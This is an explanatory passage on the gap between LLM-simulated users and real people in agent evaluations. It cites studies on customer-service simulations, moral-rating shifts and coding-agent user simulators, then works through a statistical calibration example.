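*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulation scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulated users tended to be too polite, gave too much information at once and rarely blamed the service agent. A prompt designed to fix these faults made one model resemble people less overall. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated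 users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not extend to coding, but a simulated user who politely explains exactly what is wrong would make the monitor's job look much easier than it is.

Language models standing in for people can match their answers on familiar material and still differ from them when the wording changes slightly. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to rate how moral various actions were, from about −4 to 4. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.9, and GPT-4o-mini rated it at −3.9. When the researchers changed "shame" to "shave", people's average rose to 0.5, but the model's stayed at −3.8. The researchers recommend checking models against people for every new use.

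Coding researchers have begun to make such checks. *SWE-Together* (2026) tests coding agents with simulated users based on the real sessions in SWE-chat. It reports whether the simulated user made the same requests as the original user, separately from whether the final code was correct. This check is useful, but a simulated user could make all the same requests and still describe errors more clearly than the original user did.

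Many researchers justify using simulated participants by showing that they respond like real people in one setting, then rely on the simulation in a related one. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) consider this useful for exploration but not for confirming a result. They cite a comparison of language models with people across 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

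The alternative is statistical calibration, which uses a smaller sample of real people to correct the simulation. Suppose readers are right about 85 percent of answers in 2,000 simulated conversations. On a random sample of 200 of the same tasks, they are right 84 percent of the time with simulated users and 70 percent with real ones. Subtracting this 14-point difference from 85 gives a corrected estimate of 71 percent. The simulated conversations make this estimate more precise than the real ones alone would only if readers tend to succeed on the same tasks with both kinds of user. Without real conversations, the company can't make the correction, but it can still use simulated users to find unclear instructions or faulty software before paying anyone to take part.
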